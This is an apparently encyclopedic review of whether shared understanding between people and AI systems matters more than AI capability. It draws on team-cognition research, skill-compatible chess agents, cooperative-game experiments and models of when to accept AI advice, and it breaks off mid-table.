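# Shared understanding versus capability in human–AI collaboration

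## What does it mean to say that shared understanding matters more than capability?

Human–AI collaboration is work that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system do together, as when a programmer writes software with an assistant that proposes code, a doctor compares her diagnosis with a model's, or a novelist tries out plots on a chatbot. Some researchers, many of them in cognitive science, think that how well the person and the AI understand each other and what they are working on deserves at least as much attention as the more obvious goal of raising the AI's capability, meaning how well it performs the task on its own. The strong form of their claim is that people gain more from an AI that they can understand and that understands them than from one that is merely more capable.

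The idea predates the technology. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a preprint that reviews sixty years of proposals, starts with J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague whose competence supplements their own. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart described the computer as one part of a system that helps a person comprehend hard problems, alongside language, working methods and training. Tong treats the two as the start of a long disagreement over whether engineers should build teammates or tools. Ben Shneiderman, who continues Engelbart's approach today, wants designers to drop the word "teammate" because it blurs who is responsible. He wants them to build "supertools", which are highly automated inside but give people a great deal of control from the outside.

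The claim about understanding applies on either side of that debate, since even someone using a tool needs some understanding of what it does. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether the machine needs a model of the user.

### The conditions for a thought partner

The clearest scholarly form of the claim comes from Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Its authors call a system a "thought partner" if it works with someone to push some piece of thinking forward, and they set three conditions for a good one:

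- It understands us. The system takes account of a person's goals, plans, limits and beliefs, including false beliefs, and changes its approach for an expert, a layperson or a child.
- We can understand it. The system acts in a way that people can read and communicates in a way that they grasp intuitively.
- Both understand the world. The system is accurate and knowledgeable, and it works from a representation of the task or domain that the person shares.

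Collins and colleagues grant that accuracy, efficiency, robustness and cost matter for any tool, but in their view a partner is distinguished by its relation to the user. They give the example of a programming assistant, which can suggest accurate lines of code and still be a poor collaborator, because much of programming consists of making structural decisions and working out why code behaves as it does. A partner would infer what the programmer is trying to build and adapt to what she does and does not know. They see the same gap in medicine, where models were becoming proficient at assessments but it was unclear whether they understood the doctor's limits or helped the doctor understand the models' limits.

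The second condition, intelligibility, is how well a person can follow, predict and act on what an AI does and produces. It differs from interpretability, which is the study of the computations inside a model. People can follow their colleagues well enough without knowing what happens in their brains, and a complete account of a network's computations might not help a user predict what the network will do next.

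The third of the three conditions, though, requires some capability. It demands accuracy and knowledge, which are what developers of stronger models pursue. An AI that gets the facts wrong fails as a thought partner however well its user understands it. Since the clearest statement of the claim already includes some capability, nobody can fairly cite it as a case for weak but transparent machines.

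The first condition is also hard to pin down, because it depends on what "understand" means for a machine. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish two main kinds of answer. Model-based accounts define understanding by what the system has inside, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. They compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes the distance from Newton's law, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with test scores must conclude that the first program understands falling objects better, while someone who looks at inner structure will favor the second.

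The two accounts also give different readings of "it understands me". On an ability-based account, an AI understands its user better if it predicts and serves that user better. That is itself a capability, so the contrast between understanding and capability starts to disappear. On a model-based account, the contrast holds. Collins and colleagues lean towards the model-based account. They want engineers to build explicit models of the task, the world and the person into the system, rather than train ever larger models and hope that such understanding emerges. Their doubts about relying on larger models rest on the language models of 2024, which they judged to imitate human behaviour fluently without reasoning robustly about the world or other minds. Later models may or may not bear that out. The second condition is the only one of the three that a system could plainly fail while its capability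 kept rising.

### Mental models, similar and accurate

In psychology, a mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to describe, explain and predict it. It is always a simplification, and it is often wrong but still useful. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022), a long review of the field, repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than they need to. They get the right answers despite misunderstanding how the machine works.

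In 1993 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse extended the idea to teams. They had good teams in mind, the kind whose members coordinate with hardly a word, and they proposed that such people hold matching models and can therefore predict what their teammates will need and do. As Andrews and colleagues summarise the proposal, each member carries up to four models:

- of the task: what the team has to do, how, and what might go wrong;
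- of the equipment: the technical systems involved and how they work;
- of the team: the habits, beliefs and skills of the other members;
- of the interaction: who has which role, and who talks to whom and when.

Later researchers often combine these into two, a model of the task and a model of the team. For human–AI pairs, it is more useful to separate models of the task, the partner and the world. A doctor and a diagnostic system may share a model of the task (rule out the dangerous conditions first) and of the world (how those conditions appear in patients), while the doctor doesn't know that the system does badly on patients with two illnesses at once. Her model of the partner is wrong, and better medical knowledge on either side would not correct it. The AI also doesn't fit neatly into the original list, because it is both equipment and a teammate.

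A mental model in this sense is long-lived, and a person can "run" it to get a prediction. Situation awareness, by contrast, is a person's grasp of what is happening now, and it comes from applying mental models to what the person sees. Experimenters often measure situation awareness as a stand-in for mental models, for instance by asking a pilot and a co-pilot what air traffic control will say next.

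Lim and Klein (2006) give the usual reason why matching mental models help. When work is urgent or unpredictable, there is little time to talk, so people who see the situation alike can anticipate one another where others would have to stop and discuss. "Shared" here means compatible, not necessarily identical. A surgeon and an anaesthetist don't need the same knowledge, but their understandings of the situation need to fit together, and each needs to know what to leave to the other. Researchers call that last arrangement transactive memory, in which members hold different knowledge and everyone knows who knows what.

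Two measures of a shared model are easily confused. Similarity is how closely partners' models match each other, and accuracy is how closely they match the facts, or at least an expert's view of the facts. Andrews and colleagues quote Nancy Cooke, a leading researcher on team knowledge, as saying that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". Similarity is enough when the content is a convention, such as which side people pass on in a corridor, but partners' models of an aircraft's flight characteristics must also be accurate.

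A doctor and an AI model that both learned from the same flawed records can agree on every case, predict each other perfectly and still harm patients. Some theorists define shared mental models by similarity alone, and on that definition the doctor and the AI model share one. Anyone who claims that shared understanding is beneficial must therefore mean more than agreement. How much more is unclear, because useful understanding often includes some falsehood. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree on whether understanding must be true at all, since scientists learn so much from idealizations such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents.

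### Common ground

Common ground is what partners know and know that they both know. They build and repair it by communicating. Two pilots who have each studied the same manual have matching mental models, but they lack common ground if neither knows what the other has read. Herbert Clark and his co-authors developed the concept around 1990 in research on conversation.

Andrews and colleagues describe building shared understanding as a cycle. One partner says how she sees things. The other checks that he has understood, asks for clarification, accepts or rejects the idea, and says where he now stands. Their review includes a study of teams in a business simulation, in which Van den Bossche and colleagues (2011) found that shared models were associated with constructive conflict, meaning disagreements that members worked through by argument. They found no such link for building on one another's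 suggestions. If the same holds for machines, an assistant that accepts whatever its user says would skip the step that brings their understanding into agreement. This is an extrapolation, because the study tested only human teams.

Common ground also changes over time. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues point out that close collaborators invent vocabulary to make use of what they already share, and that current theories of communication don't explain this well. Most formal models let speakers choose only from a small, fixed set of phrases. Nobody yet has a good account of how two partners, human or otherwise, develop a private shorthand over months or years.

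### What human teams show

The best evidence that shared understanding affects results comes from all-human teams. In an early experiment, reported in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly simulated air combat missions. Each student separately judged how closely a set of concepts were related, two at a time. An algorithm turned these judgements into a network, and the overlap between partners' networks measured how far they shared a model. Pairs with more overlap in their models of the task or of the team went on to work together better and perform better. Once Mathieu and colleagues accounted for how well the pairs worked together, shared models had no further connection with effectiveness. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Lim and Klein also found that similarity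 in both kinds of model predicted performance.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 65 such studies, covering 3,738 teams and roughly 18,000 people. They looked at "team cognition", a term that takes in both shared mental models and transactive memory. Its correlation with team performance, after a correction for unreliable measurement, was .38 (on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). Squared, that comes to about 14% of the variation in performance. The figure falls when only objective measures count, such as the number of targets a team destroyed, and it differs by type of understanding:

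| What researchers measured in the team | Correlation with performance, all measures | Correlation with objective performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team cognition of any kind | .38 | .31 |
| Similarity of members' mental models | .30 | .25 |
| Accuracy of members' mental models | .34 | .30 |
| Transactive memory (who knows what) | .44 | .42 |

Similarity and accuracy are too close to rank by how strongly they are associated with performance. Transactive memory, which means dividing up knowledge and knowing where to turn for it, has a stronger association with better performance than thinking alike does. This may be the most useful result here for human–AI work.

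*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a companion analysis of 23 studies, found that shared models went with better performance however researchers measured them. But only measures of how people organise their knowledge, such as the pairwise judgements in the flight experiment, predicted how well members worked together; rating scales, which record how much people know or how far they agree, did not.

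These results are solid, but two things limit what we can conclude from them. The strength of the relation varies widely across settings. For similarity of mental models, the correlation should fall between .05 and .54 in 80% of settings. The pattern across settings also doesn't match the theory. If shared models help because teams have no time to talk, they should help most in action teams, such as combat or surgical teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted this but found the reverse for performance, with correlations of .25 in action teams, .40 in decision-making teams and .52 in project teams.

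Causation also runs in both directions, because good teamwork produces shared understanding as well as resulting from it. The correlation between transactive memory and teamwork was .78 in non-experimental studies and .49 in experiments. A gap this large suggests that some of the non-experimental association comes from something other than understanding causing good teamwork, though the two groups of studies differ in other ways too.

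DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team cognition helps explain performance beyond other influences. Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4%. But the comparison left out individual members' skill, which is the largest gap in the evidence for the claim about capability. Some measures of team cognition also include skill. One of the pooled studies scored a team's knowledge of its task by averaging members' marks on course assignments, and better students would be expected to perform better anyway. The research on human teams therefore supports the claim that shared understanding matters, but provides very little evidence on whether it matters more than members' skill.

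### From people to machines

Even the weaker statement may not transfer to AI. Andrews and colleagues looked for research on shared mental models between people and machines. They found no formulation of the idea that had been quantitatively linked to better team performance, and no study that had taken measurements from both the human and the AI. One experiment had people work with robots in a virtual task and compared robots built to share a model among themselves with robots that were not. It did not measure the quality of the shared model or elicit the people's mental models. Another study asked participants to rate how well they and a virtual character understood each other, which recorded their impression of understanding.

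Part of the difficulty is that people adjust to each other and many machines do not. If an AI always waits its turn, or recognises only certain commands, the person has to do all the adapting. How similar their expectations are then depends only on how accurately the person understands the machine's fixed behaviour. Most systems also had a model of their task but not of their user.

Some of these obstacles are now dated. Andrews and colleagues assumed "narrow" AI, built for one job, and thought that an AI could hardly fill in a questionnaire or sit for an interview. Chatbots now do both easily, but their answers may not describe what drives their behaviour. For the theory, the answers are useful only if they do, because a shared model consists of the expectations partners actually act on.

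Members of a flight crew or a project group also differ in skill, but only within human limits. An AI can be far better than its user at one part of a job and far worse at the next, and it can improve from one month to the next while the user stays the same. A correlation found in teams of people with similar abilities therefore gives no guidance on what happens when one partner becomes far more capable than the other.

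A test of whether shared understanding matters more than capability needs to vary both what the person understands and how good the AI is. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) varies both in an experiment with a simulated AI. Online volunteers played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe, while an "AI Mission Computer" gave a scripted assessment of each landing. Some participants first saw information on satellites, dust storms and entry angle, some also had to answer questions about it, and some got none. In one phase, with 90 people, the computer was right about every landing path. In a second phase, with another 90, it was right only 60% of the time, and it failed under a particular condition that participants had not been told about.

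Participants who got the context first made better judgements before and after they received the computer's advice, and were better at telling when that advice was wrong. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as an improvement in shared situation awareness. But the computer's reading of conditions around Mars was always correct, so a participant who agreed with it on that point was simply right. The computer also had no information about the participant. The experiment supports a narrower but still useful claim, that people use an AI's advice better when they understand the situation for themselves.

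### Three readings of "matters more"

Even with the definitions so far, "understanding matters more than capability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. To distinguish them, let V(c, u) be the value a person gets from working with an AI of capability c when the level of shared understanding is u, and let V₀ be the value the person achieves alone.

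The marginal reading compares two improvements. It holds that a step up in understanding yields more than a comparable step up in capability:

V(c, u + Δu) > V(c + Δc, u)

The weak point of this reading is the word "comparable", since understanding and capability have no common unit. A step in understanding and a step in capability might count as comparable if they cost a developer the same, or if each covers the same share of the range found among existing systems. Which one matters more could depend on the definition chosen. The reading can also be true of today's systems in one profession and false in another, or false in the same profession five years later.

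The threshold reading holds that without some minimum of understanding, capability yields nothing. Below some level of u, V(c, u) never rises above V₀, however large c becomes. Capability could still matter far more than understanding once that minimum is met. The threshold reading is also easy to overstate, because the minimum must be very low for some tasks. The people who kept pressing "clear" got correct sums from a machine they misunderstood, although they did know what a sum was and could tell roughly what size the answer should be.

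On the harm reading, which is the strongest, more capability makes things worse beyond some point for a given level of understanding, so V falls as c rises. Over-reliance could produce this result. Srivastava and colleagues note that people tend to credit automation with knowledge they lack themselves, sometimes even after they have seen it fail. If users trust a stronger system more, they may check it less and miss the errors that remain. Whether those errors do more harm than the better advice does good is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between spell-checking and surgery.

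A toy calculation shows that one reading can be true while another is false. Let V be c times u, with both between 0 and 1, and take an AI with capability 0.9 and understanding 0.3. The value is 0.27. Raising understanding by 0.1 brings it to 0.36, while raising capability by 0.1 brings it only to 0.30, so the marginal reading holds. With the two starting numbers swapped, it fails. If understanding is zero, the value is zero at every level of capability, which roughly matches the threshold reading. More capability never lowers the value, so the harm reading is always false. If V were c plus u instead, equal increases in either would add equal value, and none of the three readings would hold. No one has shown that real collaboration follows either formula, but the multiplicative one captures what many defenders of understanding seem to think, which is that a lack of understanding reduces the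 value more as the AI gets better.

One version of the opposing view is that further gains in capability help more than further gains in understanding. Another is that collaboration requires so little understanding that ordinary users already have enough. A third is that people need proof that a system works reliably but do not need to know how it works. The modern digital camera, which Tong offers as an example of Shneiderman's supertool, fits this third version well. It makes many automatic decisions about light and movement that few photographers could explain, but the photographer still decides what the picture looks like.

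### Beneficial in what sense

The word "gain" also needs clarifying, because an AI can benefit a person in ways that conflict. It can produce better results now, such as a more accurate diagnosis, a working program or a finished report. It can give the person lasting skill and knowledge. It can also leave people in control, able to notice when the system is going wrong and to correct or stop it. Collins, Wong and colleagues would also ask whether people found the work respectful, dignified, fair or even fun, but most of the dispute between understanding and capability is about results, skill and control.

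Suppose someone does her taxes with software she doesn't understand. This year's return is correct, so by the first measure she has gained, but she has learned nothing about tax. She has control only to the extent that she can spot a wrong figure, an ability she may never need or may need badly once. A supporter and a critic of the software could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether it was good for her.

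Each kind of benefit also calls for a different kind of understanding. For better results now, a model of the partner may be enough: knowing when to follow the AI and when to ignore it. Lasting skill requires a model of the task and the world, which a person could learn from an AI whose inner workings stay opaque, as a student can learn chess from a grandmaster without reading his mind. Control requires some ability to predict what the system will do in new situations, and a good record in familiar ones may be a poor guide.

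How plausible each of the three readings is depends on the benefit. For lasting knowledge, the threshold reading is almost self-evident, since a person who follows nothing of what an AI produces can hardly learn the subject from it. The harm reading is most plausible for control, because a more capable system that nobody can follow may be harder to correct and can do more before anyone tries to correct it. For results now, which most of the experiments study, none of the readings is obvious in advance. A sufficiently good AI might deliver excellent results to someone who understands neither it nor the problem, so the marginal reading is an empirical claim that could turn out true or false.

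## Can a weaker AI be the better partner?

Research on human teams leaves open whether understanding matters more than skill, partly because nobody can make a team member more considerate of her partner and worse at the job at the same time. Engineers can do this with chess programs. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built programs that were worse than a leading chess engine at ordinary chess but took account of a weak teammate, then counted the points each kind of team won. They were studying skill-compatibility, a strong agent's ability to act so that a weaker partner can take over and still do well.

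### Two engines and two games

The experiment uses two existing chess engines. Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned mostly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Maia's developers trained it on the games of ordinary online players to predict the move that a person of a given rating would make, mistakes included. It therefore plays at roughly the level of a club player and blunders in the same positions. In the experiment, Maia stands in for the human.

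Each team pairs a strong partner with a weak one, Maia. The teams play two variants of chess. In the first, a coin toss before each turn decides which partner moves, and the partners cannot confer. In the second, known as hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move with a piece of that type.

Leela's obvious weakness in both games is that it plans as though it will make every later move itself. When a coin flip decides who moves, it may steer towards a position that wins only with six precise moves in a row, and then Maia may have to make the next one. In hand-and-brain chess, it may name the knight because one knight move is brilliant, even though the other knight moves lose and Maia is likely to pick one of them.

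Hamade and colleagues tried three ways of building a better partner:

- The tree agent searches through possible continuations as Leela does, but wherever Maia would be the one to move, it uses a prediction of Maia's move in place of the best move.
- The expector looks only a short way ahead. It considers what Maia is likely to do next and picks the option with the highest average chance of winning.
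- The attuned agent has no separate calculation about its partner. It learns by playing the team game itself, and training strengthens whatever choices lead to wins in that game.

The best of these agents was clearly a better partner for Maia than Leela was, despite being weaker at ordinary chess. Paired with Maia, it took up to about 66% of the points against teams of Leela and Maia, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Without partners, none of the agents scored more than 14% against Leela. Under the standard chess rating formula, 66% corresponds to a lead of about 115 rating points and 14% to a deficit of about 315.

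Similarity to Maia alone does not explain why the new agents did well. If it did, Maia's ideal partner would be another Maia. When the researchers tested this, a team with Maia in the strong partner's seat took only 7.5% of the points in one game and 27.5% in the other. The successful agents were still far stronger than Maia, and they drew on Leela's ability to judge positions. They gave up some strength in solo play to reach positions that Maia could handle.

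### How the weaker player wins

A hypothetical example shows how this trade can help the team. Suppose the strong partner must choose between two moves, and a single coin toss then decides which partner plays the rest of the game. After move A, the team wins 90% of games if the strong partner plays on and 40% if the weak one does. After move B, the figures are 80% and 60%. The team therefore wins 65% of games with A (the average of 90% and 40%) and 70% with B.

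An engine that assumes it will keep control compares 90 with 80 and picks A. Even if a stronger engine could win every game after move A, the team's chances would rise only to 70%, the same as with B. A perfect player that ignored its partner would therefore do no better here than a good one that took its partner into account. This is a case where the marginal reading of "understanding matters more", described in the previous section, holds.

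It holds only because the weak partner has so much of the work. If the coin is biased, the answer changes:

| Chance that the strong partner plays on | Move A wins | Move B wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 67% | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 85% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% |

If the AI does more than two-thirds of the job alone, A is better. So the case for a compatible partner gets weaker as the person has to act less often. The rules of both chess variants give the weak partner a large part in the game. Many employers would not give an employee such a large part in the work if the AI were as much better than the employee as Leela is than Maia.

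In the real games, the opposing team has a Maia too, so an agent can raise its team's score either by leaving its own Maia in positions that Maia plays well or by leaving the other team's Maia in positions that Maia plays badly. Hamade and colleagues call the first helping and the second tricking. Only helping has much to do with collaboration. An AI assisting a radiologist has no opponent to trick, so the 66% may overstate how useful the same skill would be in a hospital.

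The tree agent and the expector satisfy something like the first condition for a thought partner, that the system understands us, since each explicitly predicts what its partner will do. The attuned agent satisfies it only on an ability-based account, because it serves its partner well without a built-in model of the partner. None of these agents explains anything. Maia has no model of its teammate and just plays the position in front of it, so the understanding runs one way, from the strong partner to the weak one. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an AI's model of its partner can be more useful than extra strength, but no evidence about whether the partner benefits from understanding the AI.

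### What happens when the partner is a person

The agents also had an advantage that they would lose with people. Because Maia is a program, an agent can consult a working model of it before every move, but no such model exists of a particular person. Even Maia, which was built to imitate people, predicts a player's exact move only about half the time. However, Maia never adapts, whereas a person might learn within a few games what her partner tends to do, even if that partner is Leela. The gap between the two kinds of team could then shrink. Hamade and colleagues did not test this by pairing people with a compatible agent in some games and with Leela in others.

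The closest example in chess is a small study of people playing hand-and-brain with Maia, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025). The study changed the usual rules so that the person chose before each turn whether to name the piece or move it. Yang reports in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* that eight members of a local chess club took part, with ratings from 400 (a beginner) to 2200 (a very strong amateur). Maia was set to a rating of 1500, which the players were not told. After practising on four positions, each played a full game with Maia against a computer opponent of about their own strength.

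Maia was chosen because its human-like errors were supposed to make its decisions easier to interpret and the teamwork more realistic. But both novices and advanced players said they lacked trust in it and generally did not feel part of a team. Yang gives three reasons: Maia's moves did not fit the players' intentions, it gave them no feedback, and choosing a role on every turn was tiring. Players who won trusted Maia more than players who lost, though winning may have caused the trust. Some players took an unexpected move as a sign of deeper insight, even though Maia was imitating a club player.

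The study had eight participants and no comparison engine, so we can't tell whether Maia was a better or worse teammate than Leela would have been. It also doesn't test skill-compatibility, because Maia doesn't adjust its play to its partner. If anything, the study resembles the control condition of the earlier experiment, in which Maia took the strong partner's role. It does suggest that behaving like a human is not enough to create common ground. The players could not ask Maia why it chose a move or get an explanation from it.

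Better models of human players have appeared since Maia. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, an engine that learned from records of human games to predict which moves people play, how long they think and when they resign. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, one version of Allie matched its opponents' strength to within 49 rating points on average. A compatible partner would need this sort of model if its teammate might be anyone from a novice to a grandmaster. But people played against Allie, and an evenly matched opponent may still be an awkward teammate.

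### Overcooked and Hanabi

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2019) tested human–AI teams outside chess, in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks make and serve onion soup in a cramped kitchen and receive a joint score. Agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies and much worse with people.

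Carroll and colleagues offer an explanation for why this problem had not attracted more notice. Most of the famous successes of self-trained AI came in two-player games of pure competition, such as chess and Go. An agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent is safe in these games, because an opponent's mistakes can only help it. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. If an agent has trained with a copy of itself and learned that both cooks always walk clockwise, a person who walks the other way blocks the corridor, and the agent may not have learned how to respond.

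To fix this, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, trained a simple program to imitate them, and trained a new agent alongside the imitator. This agent generally scored higher than the self-trained agents when playing with people it had never played with before. The imitator was only a rough model of human habits, but training with it still helped.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, a 2021 paper by DJ Strouse and colleagues, complicates this lesson. They trained an agent for the same game with varied artificial partners, including half-trained ones that still played badly, and used no recordings of people. The agent did better with human partners than both self-trained agents and one trained with an imitation of human play, and people strongly preferred it. It had learned to cope with partners of many kinds and skill levels, without a specific model of how humans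 cook. Whether that counts as understanding people or just as more robust capability depends on one's account of machine understanding.

Hanabi is a harder test, because the players have to read each other's intentions. In this card game, each player sees everyone's cards except her own. The players must lay out the cards in order, and can share information about them only through a limited number of restricted hints. A good player therefore considers why her partner gave a particular hint at that moment. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had 29 people play with two agents, one that had learned the game by a method meant to make it work well with unfamiliar partners and one that followed rules a programmer had written.

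The two kinds of team had no statistically significant difference in score, but players clearly preferred the rule-based agent, which they found easier to understand and trust and better at teamwork. Scores alone would not have shown that people disliked working with the other agent. The result also challenges the expectation that people will score higher with a partner they understand better, although a sample of 29 could easily miss a modest effect. A few games is also too short a period for a preference to affect whether people keep using a system.

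In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hengyuan Hu and colleagues trained a Hanabi agent to do well with a model of human players while keeping its own play close to human conventions. With a varied group of unfamiliar human players, the agent did better than expert human players did in the same position. It was both strong and compatible because it searched for good moves among those that people would be likely to interpret correctly. However, Hu and colleagues had large amounts of human play to learn from, and such data is rarely available in most kinds of work.

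Together with the chess results, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that an AI's performance on its own or with copies of itself is a poor guide to its performance with people. They are weaker evidence that people must understand the AI, because in nearly all the experiments the improvement came from training the AI to deal with its partner.

### A less accurate adviser

In most offices and clinics, the AI gives advice and the person decides, rather than the two taking turns. Freestyle chess, covered in a later section, also works this way, with people consulting engines and choosing the moves themselves. Two quite different arguments suggest that a less accurate adviser can still be the better one.

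The first comes from Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who in 2021 asked in a paper's title, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They answered no, and proposed that developers should train an AI directly for the performance of the team. In their model, a person sees a recommendation and either accepts it or solves the problem herself. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem herself costs λ in time and effort. If she is right with probability a when she works alone, she should accept the recommendation whenever the chance that it is correct is greater than

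a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose a person working alone is right 90% of the time, a mistake loses as much value as a correct answer gains (β = 1), and the effort of doing the work subtracts 0.2. She then does better by accepting an AI's advice whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. One imaginary adviser is right 85% of the time on every sort of case, so she always accepts its advice and the team is right 85% of the time. Another is right 98% of the time on half of the cases and 60% on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 79%. She accepts its advice on the first half and does the second half herself, so the team is right 94% of the time. After subtracting her effort, the average value per case is 0.70 with the first adviser and 0.78 with the second, even though the second is less accurate overall.

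The advantage depends entirely on her being able to tell the two halves apart. If she can't, and accepts every recommendation, she is right 79% of the time and would have been better off with the other adviser. Bansal and colleagues assumed a person who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right and acts sensibly on that knowledge. They trained models on data from high-stakes fields and found that the most accurate model did not always give the best expected team result, but their calculations represented the human with a formula. The argument therefore depends on how well real people learn where an AI goes wrong.

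Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, makes the second argument, which concerns information. A slightly weaker AI can help a team more if what it knows is independent of what the person knows. For example, a surgeon might estimate how long operations will take with a typical error of 10 minutes. One AI has a typical error of 8 minutes, but it uses much the same evidence as she does, so its errors closely follow hers (a correlation of 0.8). Another has a typical error of 9 minutes, but its errors are unrelated to hers. Averaging her estimate with the better AI's gives a typical error of about 8.5 minutes, which is worse than that AI's estimate alone. Averaging it with the weaker AI's reduces the error to about 6.7 minutes, which is better than either of them could do alone.

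This fits the finding from human teams that performance is more closely associated with transactive memory, or knowing who knows what, than with thinking alike. It also counts against the idea that a good partner thinks like its user, since an AI that sees every case as its user does will be easy to follow but have little to add.

Moehring's experiments suggest that people don't get these gains automatically. He and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School discuss why in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In an interview, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), he describes disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Nikhil Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reports that AI predictions did not reliably improve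 the radiologists' diagnoses, whereas more information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

That second error is a subtle failure to understand the partner. A radiologist could know the AI's exact accuracy and still make it, because she would also need to know how much its mistakes overlap with hers. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people can correct such errors, it is usually better to give each case to the radiologist or to the AI than to have them work on it together. The evidence of how much understanding could help therefore also supports letting the better party decide alone.

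Incentives are another reason an organisation might prefer a weaker AI. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports an argument that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. If checking a case takes a reviewer effort she values at $1, and her employer rewards her only for errors she finds, the reward has to be at least $10 when one case in ten is wrong and $1,000 when one in a thousand is. An employer might therefore rationally choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or stop the checking and accept occasional failures. The argument is sound, but it concerns attention rather than understanding, since a reviewer who understood the system perfectly would still have little reason to check.

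### The experiment that is still missing

An experiment to find out whether understanding or capability matters more would have to vary both, with human participants. In the simplest version, half the participants would work with a strong AI and half with a weaker one, and half of each group would get the means to understand their partner well. The chess experiment varies strength and compatibility together and has no human participants. The Hanabi experiment has human participants and two agents that differ in how understandable they are, but it doesn't vary the strength of each. Srivastava and colleagues' simulated Mars landings come closer, because the computer was more accurate in one phase than in the other, but they varied how much participants knew about the situation rather than about the AI.

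Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 empirical studies of people working with autonomous agents, published between 2007 and 2024. They found the research fragmented. Many studies started from the researchers' intuitions and lacked a coherent theory, and few examined how teams grow and improve over time. Change over time matters here because a partner that is frustrating on the first day may be the better one after a month.

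### When the partner's way of working should change

No such experiment would answer a further objection to skill-compatibility. In spring 2026 *Nature* published a commentary on the chess study, and Briefly's *The hidden costs of 'helpful' AI* reproduces its main points. The commentary endorses the test that the chess study implies, arguing that it is better for designers to check whether people can act productively on an AI's output than whether they can understand it. But it points out that chess is unusually simple because its rules and aim stay the same, whereas doctors, lawyers and teachers continually adjust how they work. For a profession, the commentary argues, it is equally important that "the field retains the capacity to innovate".

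A compatible AI could keep its human partner from improving. The agents in the chess study succeed by avoiding positions that Maia handles badly. This doesn't hold Maia back, because Maia will never learn to handle them, but a person might. A chess coach with a promising pupil would sometimes steer her into such positions on purpose, lose a few games, and end up with a pupil who wins 70% from positions where she used to win 40%. Similarly, an AI tuned to what doctors can act on today would also have learned their current habits, including the ones they are about to abandon, and would make those habits a little more comfortable to keep.

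The objection doesn't favour raw capability, though, because a profession can hardly take up new methods from an AI whose advice its members can't use. When researchers taught grandmasters some concepts from a stronger engine, they had to select ones that people could learn. But the objection does mean that the AI that gets the best results from people at their current skill may be the wrong one for helping them improve, and we can't tell the difference from a score at the end of the game.

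## How much depends on what people know about the AI's strengths and errors?

A less accurate AI adviser can be more useful than a more accurate one, but only if the user can tell when to ignore its advice. To do that, the user has to learn the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function that takes a case and the AI's answer, and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it isn't. At its simplest, the user's mental model of the AI is a guess at that function, based on what the user can see of the case.

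A lending model's decision boundary separates the applicants it would accept from those it would refuse, while its error boundary separates the applicants it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. A bank clerk could know exactly which applicants the model would refuse without knowing which refusals are mistakes.

A user and an AI may also have different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his pills, a fact missing from his records, while the AI may use blood-test trends that she has never looked at. The AI's errors can then look random to her even when they follow a strict rule in its data.

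### Ninety right answers or eighty

Suppose a person has 100 cases to decide and can use one of two AIs. AI X gets 90 right, but nobody can anticipate which 10 it will get wrong. AI Y gets only 80 right, but its 20 errors all fall on one recognisable kind of case, and the person working alone would get 17 of those 20 right.

| What the user does | Right answers with X | Right answers with Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
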